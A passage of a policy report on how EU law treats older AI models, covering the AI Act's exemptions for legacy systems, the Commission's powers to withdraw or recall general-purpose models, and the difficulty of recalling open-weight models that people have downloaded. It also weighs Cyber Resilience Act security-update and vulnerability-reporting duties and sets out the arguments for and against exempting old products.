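If Birch builds its copy into a recruitment tool, the rules for high-risk systems also apply. A firm whose modification produces a high-risk system may become that system's provider, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. But if Birch launches the tool in March 2027, before the December deadline, it can keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without complying. If it designed the tool for public authorities, it has until August 2030 to comply.

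### Withdrawal and recall

The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to withdraw or recall a model. It may hold talks with the provider first, and can make any commitments the provider offers in them legally binding.

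In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission does not seem to have recalled a model yet. Its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect. A team that size may be able to investigate a few new models but could hardly monitor every old one.

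It is also unclear whether the Commission can use these powers on old models yet. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models on the market before August 2025. Article 93 contains no exception for them, so in an emergency the Commission might try to act sooner.

#### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

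A withdrawal normally stops further sales, while a recall also deals with products that customers already have. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it, but does not separately define the recall of a model.

The provider of a hosted model can do all of this by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A provider ordered to act only in the EU could block requests from there.

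For an open-weight model, the most a provider can do is take down its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies and warn users to stop using it. Such a recall might work reasonably well for businesses, which do not want a model with a known weakness and may fear legal trouble if they keep it. It would therefore give some protection against hijacking, but much less against misuse, because a fraudster can ignore the warning and the provider has no list of who downloaded the model.

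The Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, so on paper the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as people use the model. Nobody has explained how a provider could do this for copies it cannot reach. In the new ban on sexual images, lawmakers dealt with the same difficulty by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. This is realistic, but it lets a provider reduce its future obligations by giving up control at the start.

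### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also passed in 2024, covers the security of devices and software. It probably applies to an AI program that customers install on their own computers, but not to most hosted models. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for a product's expected life if that is shorter. The AI Act sets no such minimum, so a business that buys access to a model has no legal guarantee of how long the provider will keep improving its safeguards.

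The Cyber Resilience Act treats most older products as Britain treated old cars. It exempts products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*.

But one duty already covers old products. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting (Springlex, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*), including flaws in products sold years earlier (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Products You Placed on the Market Years Ago Are Covered*, 2026). The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours. The law does not require it to repair the old product, but the authorities at least learn that people are attacking it.

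A similar duty would suit old AI models. The AI Act currently requires reports of serious incidents only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and providers of old ones have until August 2027 to comply. Reporting an attack does not require retraining the model or reconstructing lost records, so the usual reasons for exempting old products hardly apply. The reports would also begin to show how often people misuse old versions, which nobody outside the providers now knows.

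### The case for exempting old products, and the case against

The European Parliament and Council's main argument is that applying the high-risk rules before the standards were ready would have made compliance significantly more expensive. They also gave existing systems four extra months to start marking their output, to avoid disrupting the market. These are good reasons for allowing more time, but not for a permanent exemption.

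Fairness is a stronger argument. A company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept records that no law then required, and it cannot go back and choose different data. Its customers may also have spent months testing a product that was lawful when they bought it, and they would have to start again if the law forced the company to change or withdraw it.

The third argument is legal certainty, meaning that companies should be able to tell what the law requires of them. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, written before the model rules took effect, the law firm Simmons & Simmons favoured postponing them to give developers this certainty. It saw the special treatment of models already on the market as a partial substitute for postponement. But a fixed deadline is at least as certain as an exemption that lasts until a "significant" change, because companies and regulators can easily disagree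 about which changes are significant.

The obvious argument against exempting old products is that they can do as much harm as new ones. Exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, because their providers avoid costs that new competitors must pay. In Britain, unprotected cars at least became fewer and less pleasant to drive every year, whereas an exempt AI system may stay on sale for as long as it makes money.

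The cost argument is also weaker for hosted AI than it was for cars, because a provider can cheaply add a filter for all its customers at once. Testing and paperwork for a high-risk system may cost far more, particularly for a small firm, which is a reason to give small firms more time to comply.

Lawmakers set a 2030 deadline for old high-risk systems meant for public authorities, so they evidently thought that old high-risk systems could eventually meet the standard. It is hard to see why the rules should protect someone whose job application goes through an old system at a town council but not someone whose application goes through one at a supermarket.
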